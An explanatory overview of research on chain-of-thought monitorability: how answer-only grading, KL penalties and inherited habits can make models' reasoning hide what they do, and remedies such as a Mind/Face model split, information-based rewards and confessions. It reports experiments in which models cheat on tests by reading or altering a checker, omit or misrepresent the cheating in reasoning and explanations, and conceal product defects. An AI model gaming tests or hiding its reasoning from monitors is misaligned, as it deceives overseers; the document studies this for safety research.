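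Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, doubted that reasoning would stay readable even when the model needs it to reach the answer. In *o1 is a bad idea*, Demski argued that outcome training rewards any pattern in the text that improves the answer. The pattern might be better reasoning, with words used in their ordinary sense, or a subtle way for the model to prompt itself that means nothing to a human reader. In principle, a model could develop a new internal language this way.

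In December 2025, OpenAI saw no clear sign that reinforcement learning made reasoning harder to monitor at the scale it examined. The company measured monitorability with 13 evaluations and followed two of its largest reinforcement learning runs. Monitorability rose in the early steps and then changed little. Models that reasoned for longer were generally easier to monitor. A smaller model that thought for longer could nearly match the performance of a larger one that thought briefly, and it was easier to monitor but used more computing. OpenAI calls this kind of trade-off a "monitorability tax".

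The early rise in monitorability looks like good news for answer-only grading, since the training didn't reward it. Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) investigated its source in *Monitorability as a Free Gift*. They trained two small open models, with 1.5 and 4 billion parameters, rewarding only correct answers and proper formatting. In most of their tests, they planted a hint in the question and asked a monitor to judge from the reasoning whether the hint had influenced the answer. The monitorability score is the share of influenced answers that the monitor caught, multiplied by the share of uninfluenced answers that it cleared. A monitor that catches 80% and clears 75% scores 0.60.

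The gains depended heavily on what the models trained on. These figures are averages over the two models:

| Training data | Largest gain in the first 300 steps | Further gain, steps 300 to 800 |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction-following (tasks with explicit constraints on the response) | 0.17 | 0.03 |
| Mathematics, code, science and instruction-following | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| The same mixture without instruction-following | 0.12 | 0.05 |
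| Code | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Mathematics | 0.11 | −0.04 |
| Science | 0.06 | 0.00 |

Instruction-following data also helped when it was added late in training. After 600 steps on the other three subjects, another 600 on instruction-following alone took the larger model's monitorability to a peak of 0.639, compared with 0.542 for the mixture without instruction-following data. Neither instruction-following ability nor general task performance predicted monitorability.

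Difficulty reduced monitorability, contrary to the simple version of the argument. When Xiong and colleagues trained the smaller model on mathematics problems it usually got wrong, its average monitorability score was 0.21, compared with 0.39 after training on easy ones. They suspect that correct answers were too rare to reinforce any consistent way of reasoning. Both models were also harder to monitor on harder test questions. A model should leave a useful trace when it can solve a problem only by writing out the steps, but when the problem is beyond its ability, it may use the hint without mentioning it.

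A further doubt comes from the networks' attention weights (the weight a network gives to each earlier piece of text as it writes). As monitorability rose, the networks attended more to the original question and, surprisingly, less to the reasoning when they answered. Attention is a crude measure of influence, and a second test gave the argument more support. The researchers altered the conclusion at the end of a chain of thought and checked whether the answer changed to match. Versions of the larger model that scored well on monitorability usually did well on this test too, but the smaller model's results were mixed. Outcome rewards can evidently make reasoning more useful to a monitor, but these results don't establish that they do so by making the answer depend more on the written reasoning.

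Models have less and less need to write out their reasoning. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Jeffrey G. Wang, Jakub Pachocki and colleagues (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought when their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes also improve this unwritten reasoning. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can increase controllability, which is how well a model can change its reasoning on request while still doing the task. Unwritten reasoning ability and controllability are imperfect stand-ins for monitorability, but the OpenAI team concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. In *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, draganover (2026) compiles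 further evidence for the link between text prediction and unwritten reasoning.

The UK's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make systems monitorable are weakening. The issue had already caused a public argument in September, when safety researchers said that GPT-6 Astra reasons less in visible text than earlier models. Constantin (2026) points out in *Astra appears to think without showing its work* that Pachocki had co-written the 2025 position paper that asked developers to report such changes. Leaving the reasoning ungraded can't prevent this kind of loss, which happens because models need the text less.

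### Evidence or training target

If the reasoning is still candid and informative, a developer could use it to punish bad plans during training, or could leave it ungraded and only read it. The argument for only reading it is partly statistical. Suppose one training run in five produces a deceptive model, and reading the reasoning exposes nine in ten of those. If the developer discards the exposed models, 2% of the original runs leave an undetected deceptive model and 80% leave an honest one, so about 2.4% of the remaining models are deceptive. If the developer instead trains every model until the reader stops objecting, the nine-in-ten figure no longer applies, and nobody knows how many deceptive models remain.

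Baker and colleagues tried a version of this choice with individual solutions. They gave the unpressured agent up to 32 attempts at a task and accepted the first one the monitor passed. Accepted solutions rarely contained cheating, even late in training, when the cheating rate of the agent trained against the monitor had climbed. However, from about the middle of training, the unpressured agent often used up all 32 attempts without producing anything acceptable. These failures are a nuisance in a product, but the developer can see from them that something has gone wrong with the agent.

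Candid reasoning has other uses as evidence. Korbak and colleagues mention models whose reasoning revealed unwelcome goals before they did anything harmful, and models that recognised they were being tested, which would make their good behaviour less reassuring. Korbak and colleagues also suggest that a developer could go back to an earlier version of the model if monitorability falls during training.

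In forum discussions of o1 and the two-model split, Demski questioned whether developers would act on deception they found in a model's reasoning. Demski pointed out that a company that promises not to train on the reasoning has given up the most obvious response. The company could discard the model, but Demski thought it would more realistically make excuses for the deception, given how much money was at stake. Demski leaned towards discouraging other laboratories from copying OpenAI's policy, though with "very low confidence".

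Companies have so far differed in how much they rely on readable reasoning for safety. OpenAI staff repaired the training tasks in 2025 in response to their monitor's findings, and Pachocki calls monitoring the chain of thought the company's "primary bet" for checking whether its alignment methods work. Anthropic's risk report doesn't currently rely much on readable reasoning, according to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*. A company gains less from leaving its models' reasoning ungraded if its safety claims rest on other evidence.

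Demski's other objection is that training rewards ungraded reasoning for helping a deceptive answer succeed, even though nobody rewards the reasoning for being deceptive. The plan to lie about testing in the earlier bug-fix example could be rewarded this way. A model could get a good deal of practice at planning deception, all of it visible in its written reasoning. If the developer later trains the model to be honest, Demski thinks it plausible that some of this planning would disappear and some would become hidden, because the earlier practice had built internal machinery that the model could use without writing anything down.

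OpenAI's coding experiment fits part of that story, since pressure on the reasoning did lead the model to cheat in ways the monitor couldn't see. The experiment didn't test whether having planned openly in the past makes hidden cheating easier. Demski preferred to keep models away from deceptive behaviour throughout training, believing that it is hard to remove once established. That is a reason to improve the grading of answers, whether or not a developer also grades the reasoning.

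The main reply is that readable reasoning was meant to reveal when alignment training has failed, not to make a model honest. One commenter on *o1 is a bad idea* said it lets developers notice that training has left the model with unintended goals, then change their methods and try again, for as long as the reasoning stays readable. Demski compared the original proposal to a canary in a coal mine. The developer keeps alignment training away from the reasoning so that any deception will show there, hopes none appears, and plans to discard the model if it does. Another participant had suggested training the answer-writing part of the system to deceive, which Demski compared to killing the canary before going into the mine.

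The warning doesn't have to be infallible either. Looking for mismatches between honest reasoning and dishonest answers will expose some deceptions and miss others, but Demski accepted that a lie detector that works only some of the time is better than none. Demski compared the model to a child who keeps a diary and has no reason to think a parent reads it. The child might not write honestly, but the parent could still learn of some deceptions that would otherwise have stayed secret. The diary helps only if the parent doesn't take a blank page as proof of good behaviour. Korbak and colleagues similarly warn that if models can misbehave without writing out their reasoning, their clean traces could create a false sense of safety.

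Even people who want to protect the evidence in hidden reasoning don't always put it ahead of training. Korbak and colleagues think it plausible, "though far from clear", that some forms of process supervision could make models much safer by correcting how they reason, and they warn that a firm commitment to leave the reasoning alone might rule out those methods. They say a developer might be justified in using such a method if it greatly improved a model's alignment and made its reasoning only slightly harder to monitor.

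## How grading only the answer changes the reasoning, and the two-model remedy

According to the private-space argument, if two chains of thought lead to the same answers and no reward depends on the reasoning itself, training favours neither. In practice, different reasoning usually leads to somewhat different answers, so a penalty on the answer can change the reasoning even if no grader sees it. *Optimizing The Final Output Can Obfuscate CoT*, a research note from July 2025, demonstrated this spillover in a small model and proposed two causes. The researchers worked under Alex Turner and Alex Cloud in MATS, a mentoring programme for AI safety research.

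### Shared weights and tidy drafts

One reason that grading only the answer can change the reasoning is that the same network normally writes both. If graders mark down answers that admit to guessing, each update changes the weights to make such admissions rarer in answers, but those weights also produce the reasoning. The network might learn to leave out these admissions only in its answers, or it might learn to write less about guessing everywhere. Both behaviors earn the same reward, so the training doesn't correct the broader one.

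The other cause would operate even if separate networks wrote the reasoning and the answer. A language model generates each word based on all the preceding text, and it tends to continue in a similar way. If the reasoning contains "I'm only guessing here", the answer is more likely to admit guessing too. Reasoning that omits the remark tends to precede higher-scoring answers, so training reinforces such reasoning.

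The MATS researchers named these causes parametric and conditional feedback spillover. In the comments, one of them later regretted the terms because they sound like two effects, when they are two proposed explanations for the same effect. If a word disappears from a model's reasoning after a penalty on its answers, the disappearance alone isn't enough to tell which cause was responsible.

### How an unread draft earns a reward

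A small calculation shows how conditional spillover works. Suppose a model can write either of two drafts in its hidden reasoning, one candid and one tidy. Both solve the task, which earns a reward of 1. The grader reads only the answer and subtracts 1 if it contains something objectionable. The candid draft leads to a penalised answer 60% of the time and the tidy draft 30% of the time, so their average rewards are:

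candid: 1 − 0.6 = 0.4

tidy: 1 − 0.3 = 0.7

If the model writes each draft half the time, the average reward is 0.55. Training compares each attempt's reward with that average, so it reinforces the tidy draft by 0.15 and discourages the candid one by the same amount, even though nobody has read either draft.

Training continues to favor the tidy draft as it becomes more common. Once the model writes it 80% of the time, the average reward is 0.64, which puts the tidy draft only 0.06 above average and the candid one 0.24 below. Each remaining candid draft is therefore penalized more heavily than before, although the difference in reward between the two drafts is still 0.3.

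The gap closes only if the answers come to depend less on the drafts. The model might learn to write acceptable answers whatever its reasoning contains, so that the grader penalises 6% of the answers after candid drafts and 3% after tidy ones. The gap would then be only 0.03. How candid the reasoning stays depends partly on whether the answers improve before the reasoning changes. If the model has already stopped writing candid drafts by the time its answers improve, the reward does not encourage it to start again.

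One remedy is to reward the reasoning for task success alone and apply the penalty only to the answer. Both drafts then earn 1, the average is 1, and training favours neither. The MATS researchers described this in the comments as a small change to the policy-gradient formula. Write R_task for the task reward and R_pen for the penalty, which is −1 for an objectionable answer and 0 otherwise. Normally the sum of the two multiplies the gradients for both texts. The modified update is:

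R_task × ∇log p(c | x) + (R_task + R_pen) × ∇log p(y | x, c)

The only difference is that R_pen no longer multiplies the gradient for the reasoning c. The answer y is under as much pressure as before. The note offers this as an idea for later work and does not test it.

The two-model remedy requires a reward with separate parts. That is easy for a puzzle, where a program checks the solution and something else checks the wording. When people rate advice, a single score covers both how sound the advice is and how pleasantly it reads, so the developer would have to work out how much of the score to credit to the reasoning.

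When training rewards task success, the same model still writes both the reasoning and the answer, so a habit learned from answers can spread to the reasoning through shared weights. As Demski objected, rewarding task success also still reinforces deceptive reasoning if the deception helps the model succeed.

### A penalty the reasoning never saw

The MATS researchers tested for spillover in Qwen3-4B, an open Alibaba model with about four billion parameters. They trained it on text puzzles with REINFORCE, a simple reinforcement learning algorithm. In most runs, they rewarded correct solutions, penalized some property of the answer, and did not score the reasoning.

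In one puzzle, the model read descriptions of objects, such as a shiny metal cube, and learned whether each one activated a detector. It then had to deduce whether a new object would activate it, and give its answer with a brief explanation. The researchers penalised each use of the word "detector" in the answer, up to a maximum. Because the word is harmless, this was a clean test of whether penalising the answer also affects the reasoning. The penalty had a clear effect across many training runs. The word also became rarer in the reasoning, and in some runs it vanished.

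In the second puzzle, the model had to find the size of the largest connected block of 1s in a grid of 0s and 1s, then submit its answer to a checking program. The researchers had added a random number to the stored solution, so the correct answer always failed. The model could pass only by cheating, either by altering the program or by reading the stored solution from it.

In some runs, the researchers penalised the phrase "ground truth", the program's label for the solution, whenever it appeared in the model's answer. The phrase almost disappeared from the reasoning as well. The model still got the solution from the program and passed as often as before.

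In other runs, a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 mini, acted as judge and penalised answers that discussed reading the checking program. The judge saw only the short explanations that the model being trained gave for its commands, not the commands or the reasoning. As training went on, the model talked less about reading the program in both its explanations and its reasoning. In most attempts, the explanations also misrepresented what the model had just done, which the researchers didn't observe in runs without the penalty.

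The average pass rate was 93.8% without the judge's penalty and 82.6% with it. Since honest work couldn't pass, these are also the rates of successful cheating. The penalty reduced cheating by about 11 percentage points but made the remaining cheating harder to detect from the reasoning.

One commenter took a more favourable view of the same numbers. The researchers had also used the judge to score the reasoning, without adding that score to the reward. The score, which is higher when the reasoning more plainly discusses reading the program, was about 0.32 without the penalty and 0.13 with it. The commenter suggested that a drop of that size, alongside an 11-point fall in the pass rate, might mean that rewards which encourage concealment also make models less competent. Alternatively, the penalty might simply have worked as a safety measure by reducing the bad behaviour.

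One of the researchers replied with the result of a single longer run. The original runs with the judge had lasted 10,000 episodes, or attempts at the puzzle. After 40,000 episodes, the measure for the reasoning had fallen to 0.05 and the pass rate was 87%, still lower than the unpenalised model's. But the model cheated more than in the shorter runs and showed less sign of it in its reasoning, which makes the drop in the pass rate much less reassuring.

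### Word avoidance, model size and other objections

The results for single words have a mundane explanation, which is that a network can make one word rarer everywhere by adjusting the few weights that control how often it produces that word. This wouldn't work for a complicated subject that the model could discuss in many ways. The MATS researchers agreed that this was a strong reason to doubt evidence from the word penalties alone, and said it was their main motivation for adding the judge. Another reader spent two hours checking the judge's code line by line and found no errors, but didn't have time to review all of it.

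Another reader pointed out that using a word once makes a model more likely to use it again, so a model under pressure to avoid a word in its answer does better if it also avoids the word in its reasoning. The researchers replied that this was what they meant by conditional spillover. The explanation makes the effect less sinister because it involves no plan to hide anything, but it doesn't help a monitor that relies on the missing words.

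A more serious objection is that the model was small. A model with four billion parameters may treat its reasoning and its answer as one long response, in which case spillover would be expected. The commenter who raised this predicted a weaker effect in models that distinguish more sharply between the two. They suggested testing larger models and telling the model that it might lose reward for admitting something in its answer but not for doing so in its reasoning. The researchers had tried only Qwen3-4B and planned to use larger models later.

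Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research suspects that much larger models have the same problem. He guesses that Anthropic's models put significantly less of their reasoning into the chain of thought than OpenAI's do, largely because Anthropic's training has in effect optimised against it. He suggests that the models don't strongly distinguish the space for thinking from the output, and sometimes think in the output, where graders score it. Greenblatt thinks this matters more than the episodes in which graders saw the reasoning by mistake.

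This is an outsider's inference from how the models behave, and no published experiment isolates the cause. Still, it suggests that a model needs more than size to keep its hidden reasoning separate from its public answer. Greenblatt also thinks the pressure mainly affects reasoning that a model tends to write but doesn't need. The pressure would make the model less inclined to think aloud without making it much better at thinking silently.

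The puzzles also made the effect easier to produce. The cheat took little or no reasoning, there was only one task of each kind, and the model couldn't earn the task reward without cheating. The penalties were designed to provoke concealment. The researchers accepted all this but said they hadn't had to search for conditions that produced the result. Both word penalties were the first they tried. The judge took several attempts, because with some instructions its penalty on the answers didn't behave sensibly.

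*Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026) offers some evidence from other settings that reasoning can become obfuscated even when training puts no optimisation pressure against it.

In the MATS experiment, the model left out words that contributed little to its performance on the task. If the task had required the written reasoning, the model would probably have had to disguise the incriminating parts so that it could keep using them. None of the results above show a model doing that. A commenter drew this distinction between omission and disguise, and the researchers agreed. They expected disguised reasoning to be difficult to produce by optimising the answer alone, although another commenter reported some success in a related experiment with direct penalties.

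Another suggestion was to make the detector puzzle harder. One detector might respond to warm colours, another to soft objects and a third to round ones, while a final one might depend on a combination of the three. A small model probably couldn't solve this without writing down intermediate results. If those results stayed readable under the same penalty, that would support the view that monitors can rely on reasoning a model needs. It would be a much worse sign than anything in the original experiment if the model still solved the puzzle after the results became unreadable.

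### One model to think, another to write

Separate models are the obvious remedy for shared weights. Daniel Kokotajlo, who first proposed the two-model split, described a version of it in a comment on the MATS note:

1. The Mind, which is the company's flagship model, takes the user's request, reasons at length and reaches a conclusion.
2. The Face, a separate model, takes the Mind's reasoning and conclusion and writes a good-looking answer.
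3. Graders score the answer according to people's preferences, and the scores train the Face.
4. The user sees the Face's answer. A third model, the Summarizer, might also give the user an accurate summary of the Mind's reasoning, with dangerous details and perhaps personal information removed.

The comment does not specify how the Mind should be rewarded. A natural choice would be to reward it for reaching a correct or useful conclusion, before the Face turns that conclusion into an answer.

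In the earlier bug-fix example, the Mind might write, "I changed two lines and haven't run the tests." If graders prefer answers that claim all tests pass, the Face may learn to make that claim. On the next request, the Mind should still write a frank record, so anyone who compares the two texts can see that the Face's claim is false. The split doesn't stop the Face from making false claims, but it gives the developer a better chance of catching them.

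The MATS researchers tried a simplified version, training two models in tandem. On the detector puzzle, the split sometimes preserved the penalised word in the reasoning, but results varied widely between runs. They called this "some positive evidence" for the technique. They also took the partial failure as evidence of conditional spillover, because the two models no longer shared weights, so the remaining pressure had to come through the text.

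The earlier numbers show why. Suppose the Face writes a penalised answer 60% of the time after reading a candid draft and 30% of the time after reading a tidy one. If the Face's penalty also counts in the Mind's reward, the Mind receives an average of 0.4 for a candid draft and 0.7 for a tidy one, just as a single model would. The researchers therefore suggested combining the split with the modified update, so that the Mind is rewarded only for completing the task.

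| | Penalty on the answer also counts against the reasoning | Reasoning rewarded for task success only |
|---|---|---|
| One model | Habits spread through shared weights, and tidy drafts earn more | Habits can still spread through shared weights |
| Mind and Face | Tidy drafts still earn more | Neither cause of spillover remains |

Even the last combination gives the Mind no incentive to be informative. *Monitorability Is Trainable* describes the chain of thought as shaped by training to produce a high-reward output, then used by a monitor to predict some property of that output. Rewarding the output needn't preserve details that matter only for that prediction. In the detector puzzle, a Mind might solve every case while referring to the objects so briefly that a reader couldn't follow what it was doing.

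The task reward also has to be free of the preferences that the split was meant to confine to the Face. If the grader that judges whether the Mind's conclusion is useful can be swayed by a confident tone, training can still reward the Mind for sounding confident.

Commenters suggested two other ways to separate the reasoning from the answer, though they reported no experiments on either. One was to give the reasoning and the answer different vocabularies, so that training a model to avoid a word in its answers wouldn't directly affect its use of the corresponding word in its reasoning. The other was to train a strong model to help a weaker one earn the reward, without training the weaker one. The strong model would gain little by flattering the weaker one, and the weaker model might refuse to carry out a cheat that it understood.

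### What the split costs

Kokotajlo had assumed that companies would resist the split, even if it worked, because it requires more computing resources. A company would have to keep both models in memory. The Face would also have to process all of the Mind's text before writing its first word, whereas a single model can reuse the intermediate results it stored while reasoning.

The MATS researchers put the upper limit at twice the computing of ordinary generation. That would happen if both models processed every token and the system kept only the output of the model whose turn it was. They expected the actual amount to be well below this. In their experiments with the checking program and the judge, training with the split took about 30% longer for the same number of episodes. They used the same model for both roles and did not optimize for speed.

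A smaller Face would use less compute, and writing up a conclusion is easier than reaching one. Compute per token is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so if the Face were a tenth of the Mind's size, even the wasteful arrangement would use only about 1.1 times as much compute as the Mind alone.

Kokotajlo was somewhat encouraged that companies already pass the raw reasoning to a second model to produce a summary for users, because they might be willing to have a second model write the answer too. But a summariser doesn't address spillover, because the model that reasons still writes the answer and receives the reward for it. To address spillover, the company would need to maintain two models and train them with different rewards.

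No developer has publicly reported training a large commercial model this way. The test with Qwen3-4B is weak evidence of how that would go, because it involved short explanations of puzzle solutions, and explaining a finished solution is easy for the Face. In longer tasks, a model issues commands, looks at the results and reasons again, perhaps hundreds of times. If the Face issues the commands, it has to process new reasoning before each one, and a misunderstanding could ruin the work. If the Mind issues them, grading those actions puts pressure directly on the Mind.

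### Habits copied from earlier models

A model can also pick up reasoning habits before reinforcement learning begins. Developers often start by fine-tuning a new model on text from an earlier one, so that it doesn't have to discover useful ways of reasoning by itself. This fine-tuning makes every token of each example more likely, as if every example had earned the same positive reward, so the new model learns the earlier model's reasoning habits along with its skill.

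Suppose spillover has taught a model to leave its doubts out of 90% of its chains of thought. A successor trained to imitate those chains of thought may start with much the same habit. Even if the developer then separated the rewards perfectly, the successor could still rarely mention its doubts, because the new rewards won't change the habit if mentioning doubts doesn't affect task success.

Redwood Research raised this possibility for OpenAI, which sometimes trains its models on the outputs of earlier ones. Staff may later find it very hard to discover what happened to the earlier models' reasoning. Redwood thinks it very plausible that inheritance and spillover both matter more for monitorability than the small amount of accidental grading disclosed in OpenAI's *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*. It concluded that company staff and outside campaigners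 would be mistaken to focus too much on preventing direct grading, since that might not be enough to keep the reasoning monitorable.

Greenblatt suggests a related problem with the examples developers use for this first stage. Some may show a model that has clearly done some reasoning without writing it down. A new model could learn from them that it needn't write down all its reasoning, and carry this habit far beyond the original tasks.

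Training on examples of reasoning from a perfectly monitorable model might not be safe either. A commenter on Redwood's review worried that imitation could teach a model that its reasoning should look nice, when it might otherwise have learned to write about its misaligned ideas, but wasn't sure how much this matters in practice. Without any examples of reasoning, a model might start from the style of ordinary chat answers, which are written to please people and may be no better.

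Developers can filter the examples, but only for problems they know how to recognise. Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design* says there is evidence that goals and values pass from model to model through the chain of thought, even after researchers filtered the text to remove some of them. It gives this evidence in reply to the objection that a model should inherit only the values its developers meant to pass on, because companies choose most reasoning examples for leading to success and can easily replace the few they choose for the values expressed in them.

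A reader of the MATS note proposed a direct test of inheritance. Researchers would first fine-tune a model on transcripts that never mention the detector, then train it on the puzzle with no penalty for the word. If the model used the word less than an ordinary model, the fine-tuning would be responsible, because nothing in the later reward discouraged it. The result would also be relevant to deliberative alignment, in which a model first learns to imitate approved reasoning.

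### A penalty for changing too much

Many developers also penalise a model for drifting too far from the version they started with. This helps to stop reinforcement learning from damaging the model's language or pushing it into strange behaviour. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, which compares how likely the current model and the starting model are to write the same text. If p_0 is the starting model's probability and β sets the strength of the penalty, an attempt's reward becomes:

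R − β × log[ p(c | x) / p_0(c | x) ] − β × log[ p(y | x, c) / p_0(y | x, c) ]

The middle term depends only on the reasoning. It gives the model a higher reward for writing what its earlier version would have written, even though no person or program has judged what the reasoning says.

For example, suppose β is 0.02 and the current model writes a frank remark about cheating half the time in a given situation, while the starting model would have written it once in a thousand times. The ratio is 500, its natural logarithm is about 6.2, and the penalty is about 0.12. If the current model also writes a bland remark half the time, and the starting model wrote it 40% of the time, the penalty for that remark is less than 0.005. The difference between the two penalties is nearly as large as the tidy draft's advantage of 0.15 in the earlier example.

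Experiments with Olmo-3-32B, an open model, have shown this effect. Researchers gave it programming problems that it could almost never solve honestly. Its instructions described several flaws in the tests and told it not to exploit them, but it learned to exploit them both with and without the KL penalty. In all three pairs of runs, the model trained with the penalty was less likely to disclose the cheating in its reasoning. Qwen-2.5-32B often failed to disclose the cheating even without the penalty, and almost always failed to with it. The penalty made up only about 2–3% of the training signal.

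The likely explanation is again whether the model needs the reasoning. When it has to work out a cheat in writing, the reward for passing the tests outweighs the small KL penalty for departing from the starting model's style. Here the instructions described the flaws, so the model could cheat without reasoning about it. Frank reasoning would then add no reward, and the KL penalty would push the text back towards what the starting model would have written.

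When the researchers applied the KL penalty only to the answer, the rate of undisclosed cheating fell by about half. Developers could also remove the penalty altogether, but the reasoning might then drift away from readable language. DeepSeek and other developers of open models have used KL penalties, while some newer training methods leave them out. The leading developers of closed models don't publish enough detail for outsiders to know whether their models' reasoning is trained under such a penalty.

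In these experiments, the versions of Olmo that openly described their cheating in their reasoning behaved worse on separate tests of misalignment than the version that didn't. The researchers suggested that a model that spells out its decision to cheat may learn the bad behaviour more thoroughly and carry it over to other situations.

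## Giving the reasoning or a confession its own grade

Even with the two-model split, nothing directly rewards a model for informative reasoning. Several research groups have tried to add such a reward by grading text that the user never sees, either the reasoning itself or a separate report written after the answer. They grade this text for what it reveals about the model's behaviour, which DeepSeek's language reward and process supervision do not do.

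Grading a model's reasoning or confession separately gives the model another grader to write for. If the reward depends on openness, the model may learn to write text that only seems open. How serious this objection is depends on what a model would write if it were maximizing only its score, which differs between proposals.

### Rewarding reasoning that predicts the answer

Suppose a model makes four attempts at the same programming problem. If each chain of thought describes the program that follows it, a reader could match the four programs to the four chains of thought. If every chain of thought contains the same few pleasantries, reading them doesn't help. Mutual information measures this difference. For a prompt x, it is the average amount by which seeing the reasoning c raises the logarithm of the probability of the answer y:

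I(y; c | x) = E[ log p(y | x, c) − log p(y | x) ]

It is zero when the answer is equally likely whatever the reasoning contains, and it grows as the answer depends more closely on the reasoning.

*Monitorability Is Trainable*, by Usman Anwar, Tim Bakker, Christos Louizos and David Krueger, turns this quantity into a reward. The training algorithm already makes a group of n attempts at each prompt, so the researchers use the group to estimate p(y | x). Attempt i earns:

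r_i = [ log p(y_i | x, c_i) − log( average of p(y_i | x, c_k) over all n chains of thought ) ] ÷ length of y_i

For example, suppose there are four attempts with one-token answers. If an answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.1 after each of the other three, the average is 0.275 and the reward is about 1.07. If the answer has a probability of 0.4 after all four chains of thought, the reward is zero.

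Every number in this calculation comes from the model's own probabilities. Nobody has to label answers as honest or dishonest, and no monitor reads the reasoning, so the training doesn't push the model to evade a particular monitor. The developer also doesn't have to list every kind of misconduct in advance. Earlier attempts to reward reasoning for leading a monitor to the right verdict had brought limited and inconsistent gains, possibly because a yes-or-no verdict contains little information about how the text should change.

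The forerunner of this work is a 2025 paper, *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, which proposed both a reward for monitor accuracy and a label-free reward based on mutual information. In a 2026 version, Anwar and colleagues prove that reasoning can help a monitor only if it carries information about the answer, but that this isn't enough. Let b be the behaviour the monitor is looking for, such as cheating on tests. If b depends only on the prompt and the answer, then:

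I(y; c | x) = I(b; c | x) + I(y; c | x, b)

The first term on the right is what the reasoning reveals about the behaviour, and the second is what it reveals about the rest of the answer. A model could raise the total through the second term alone, for example by stating the program's variable names but not whether the program cheats.

A model optimized only for this reward could take two obvious shortcuts. It could copy the answer into its reasoning, which makes the answer predictable without explaining it. It could also develop a private code, in which a harmless phrase reliably comes before a dishonest answer. The model's own probabilities would reflect the connection, but an outside reader would miss it.

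To discourage private codes, *Monitorability Is Trainable* uses a penalty to limit how far the answers that follow a given piece of reasoning move from those the original model would have given. If a phrase led to honest programs in the original model, the model is penalized for making it lead to cheating ones. The researchers apply the information reward only to the reasoning and this penalty only to the answer. They also give the same reward to the most informative quarter of attempts in each group, so that training concentrates on the least informative ones.

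Under these rules, a model can increase its reward by describing what it was already going to do or by switching to different reasoning that leads to different behaviour, and the reward doesn't favour one over the other.

### Repairing damaged reasoning

The researchers tried the method on three models whose reasoning had become less useful to a monitor for different reasons.

| Cause of the damage | Measure | Before repair | After repair |
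|---|---|---|---|
| Training for shorter reasoning | Average monitorability on science questions, from 0 to 4 | 3.48 | About 3.66 |
| Direct pressure from a monitor | Cheating programs that a monitor caught | 1.4% | 37.4% |
| Documents describing a monitor | Deceptive replies that a monitor caught | 39.5% | 93.1% |

The first model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 3.79 before the researchers trained it to reason more briefly. The repair recovered 56% of the loss and kept 80% of the reduction in length. On competition mathematics, it recovered only 24% of the loss. This is the least impressive of the three results because the damage was small and a plain reward for longer reasoning did about as well as the new method.

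The second model, a seven-billion-parameter Qwen, had learned to pass the programming tests it could see while evading a monitor. After the repair, its cheating rate fell from 86.3% to 26.6%, and the share of programs that also passed hidden tests rose from 11.2% to 48.6%. False alarms rose slightly, to 3.9%. Rewarding length alone produced reasoning just as long, but the monitor caught only 3.9% of the cheating. With the full method, the monitor still missed more than 60% of the remaining cheating.

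Most of the gain in honest programs came from the model reasoning differently. When the researchers swapped chains of thought between the old and new versions of the model, the old version already tended to write correct code after the new version's reasoning, but it had rarely reasoned that way itself.

The third model, another copy of gpt-oss-120b, answered customers' questions about faulty products. Researchers had fine-tuned it on invented documents that taught it to conceal defects and described a monitor that could get the model shut down. It denied the defect in 55.6% of the relevant conversations before the repair and 24.5% afterwards.

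The method also helped an undamaged model. The researchers trained a small DeepSeek model on three sets of harmful requests, then asked monitors to predict from part of its reasoning whether its reply would be safe. One monitor's accuracy, averaged over safe and unsafe replies, rose from 63.8% to 74.6% on the first set and by about five percentage points on each of the others. The reasoning became slightly shorter, and rewarding longer reasoning made this monitor less accurate on all three sets.

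The evidence that the reasoning began to affect the answer more is weaker. On science questions, the share of chains of thought with at least one passage that measurably changed the model's answer rose from 41.9% to 45.5%, a difference well within the margin of error.

To check for copying, the researchers deleted any copies of the answer they detected in the reasoning, and the monitors did almost as well without them. The reasoning also became more informative to monitors and judges from several companies, which should not have happened if it had been written in a private code. After allowing for length, the training didn't make gpt-oss-120b meaningfully better at controlling its reasoning on request. These checks answer the new-audience objection fairly well for the models in the study.

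These results provide less evidence about a more capable model that is trying to evade its monitor. The researchers leave that case to later work, along with whether the gains survive further training. The reward also does not directly help keep the reasoning legible, and calculating it requires a lot of compute when an agent takes many steps.

### A report graded only for honesty

OpenAI's *How confessions can keep language models honest* (2025) describes an experiment in which a version of GPT-5 Thinking writes a confession in addition to its reasoning and answer. The experiment leaves the reasoning ungraded. After the model reasons and answers as usual, a system message (an instruction from the developer) asks it to report on its answer. This confession lists the explicit and implicit instructions that the answer should have followed, assesses whether it followed each one, and notes any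 uncertainties or difficult judgement calls.

A separate reward model scores only this report, for completeness and accuracy. If k is the confession and R_k its score, the update has two parts:

R × ∇( log p(c | x) + log p(y | x, c) ) + R_k × ∇log p(k | x, c, y)

The confession can't raise or lower R, so a model that earns 1 by cheating keeps it after admitting the cheat and can earn a second reward for the admission. If OpenAI deducted points from the answer for every admitted fault, the model would do better to stay silent, much like the coding agent that lost reward when a monitor objected to its reasoning. Barak, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why We Are Excited About Confessions*, compare the separate rewards to an anonymous tip line that pays wrongdoers for turning themselves in and lets them keep the proceeds.

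According to ML Safety Newsletter's *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions*, 25% of the time OpenAI had the model perform a task but learn from its report instead of from the task. The report and the task have separate rewards, but both rewards update the same weights. *Split Personality Training* (2026) points out that training a model to confess could therefore also affect its ordinary answers. It proposes putting the honest reporter in an adapter, a small set of additional weights that is switched off while the main model answers, so that training the reporter can't change the main model.

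Barak and colleagues argue that even for a model that has learned to fool the first grader, honesty is usually the easiest way to earn the confession reward from the second. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a programming task and a 50% chance of cheating successfully, so cheating has the higher expected reward. Denying it afterwards might also work 50% of the time. But the model knows how it cheated and can point to the evidence. If the judge accepts an honest confession 90% of the time, honesty earns an average reward of 0.9, compared with 0.5 for denial. An honest confession is also easier to judge, because the judge only has to verify one stated fault instead of searching the whole answer.

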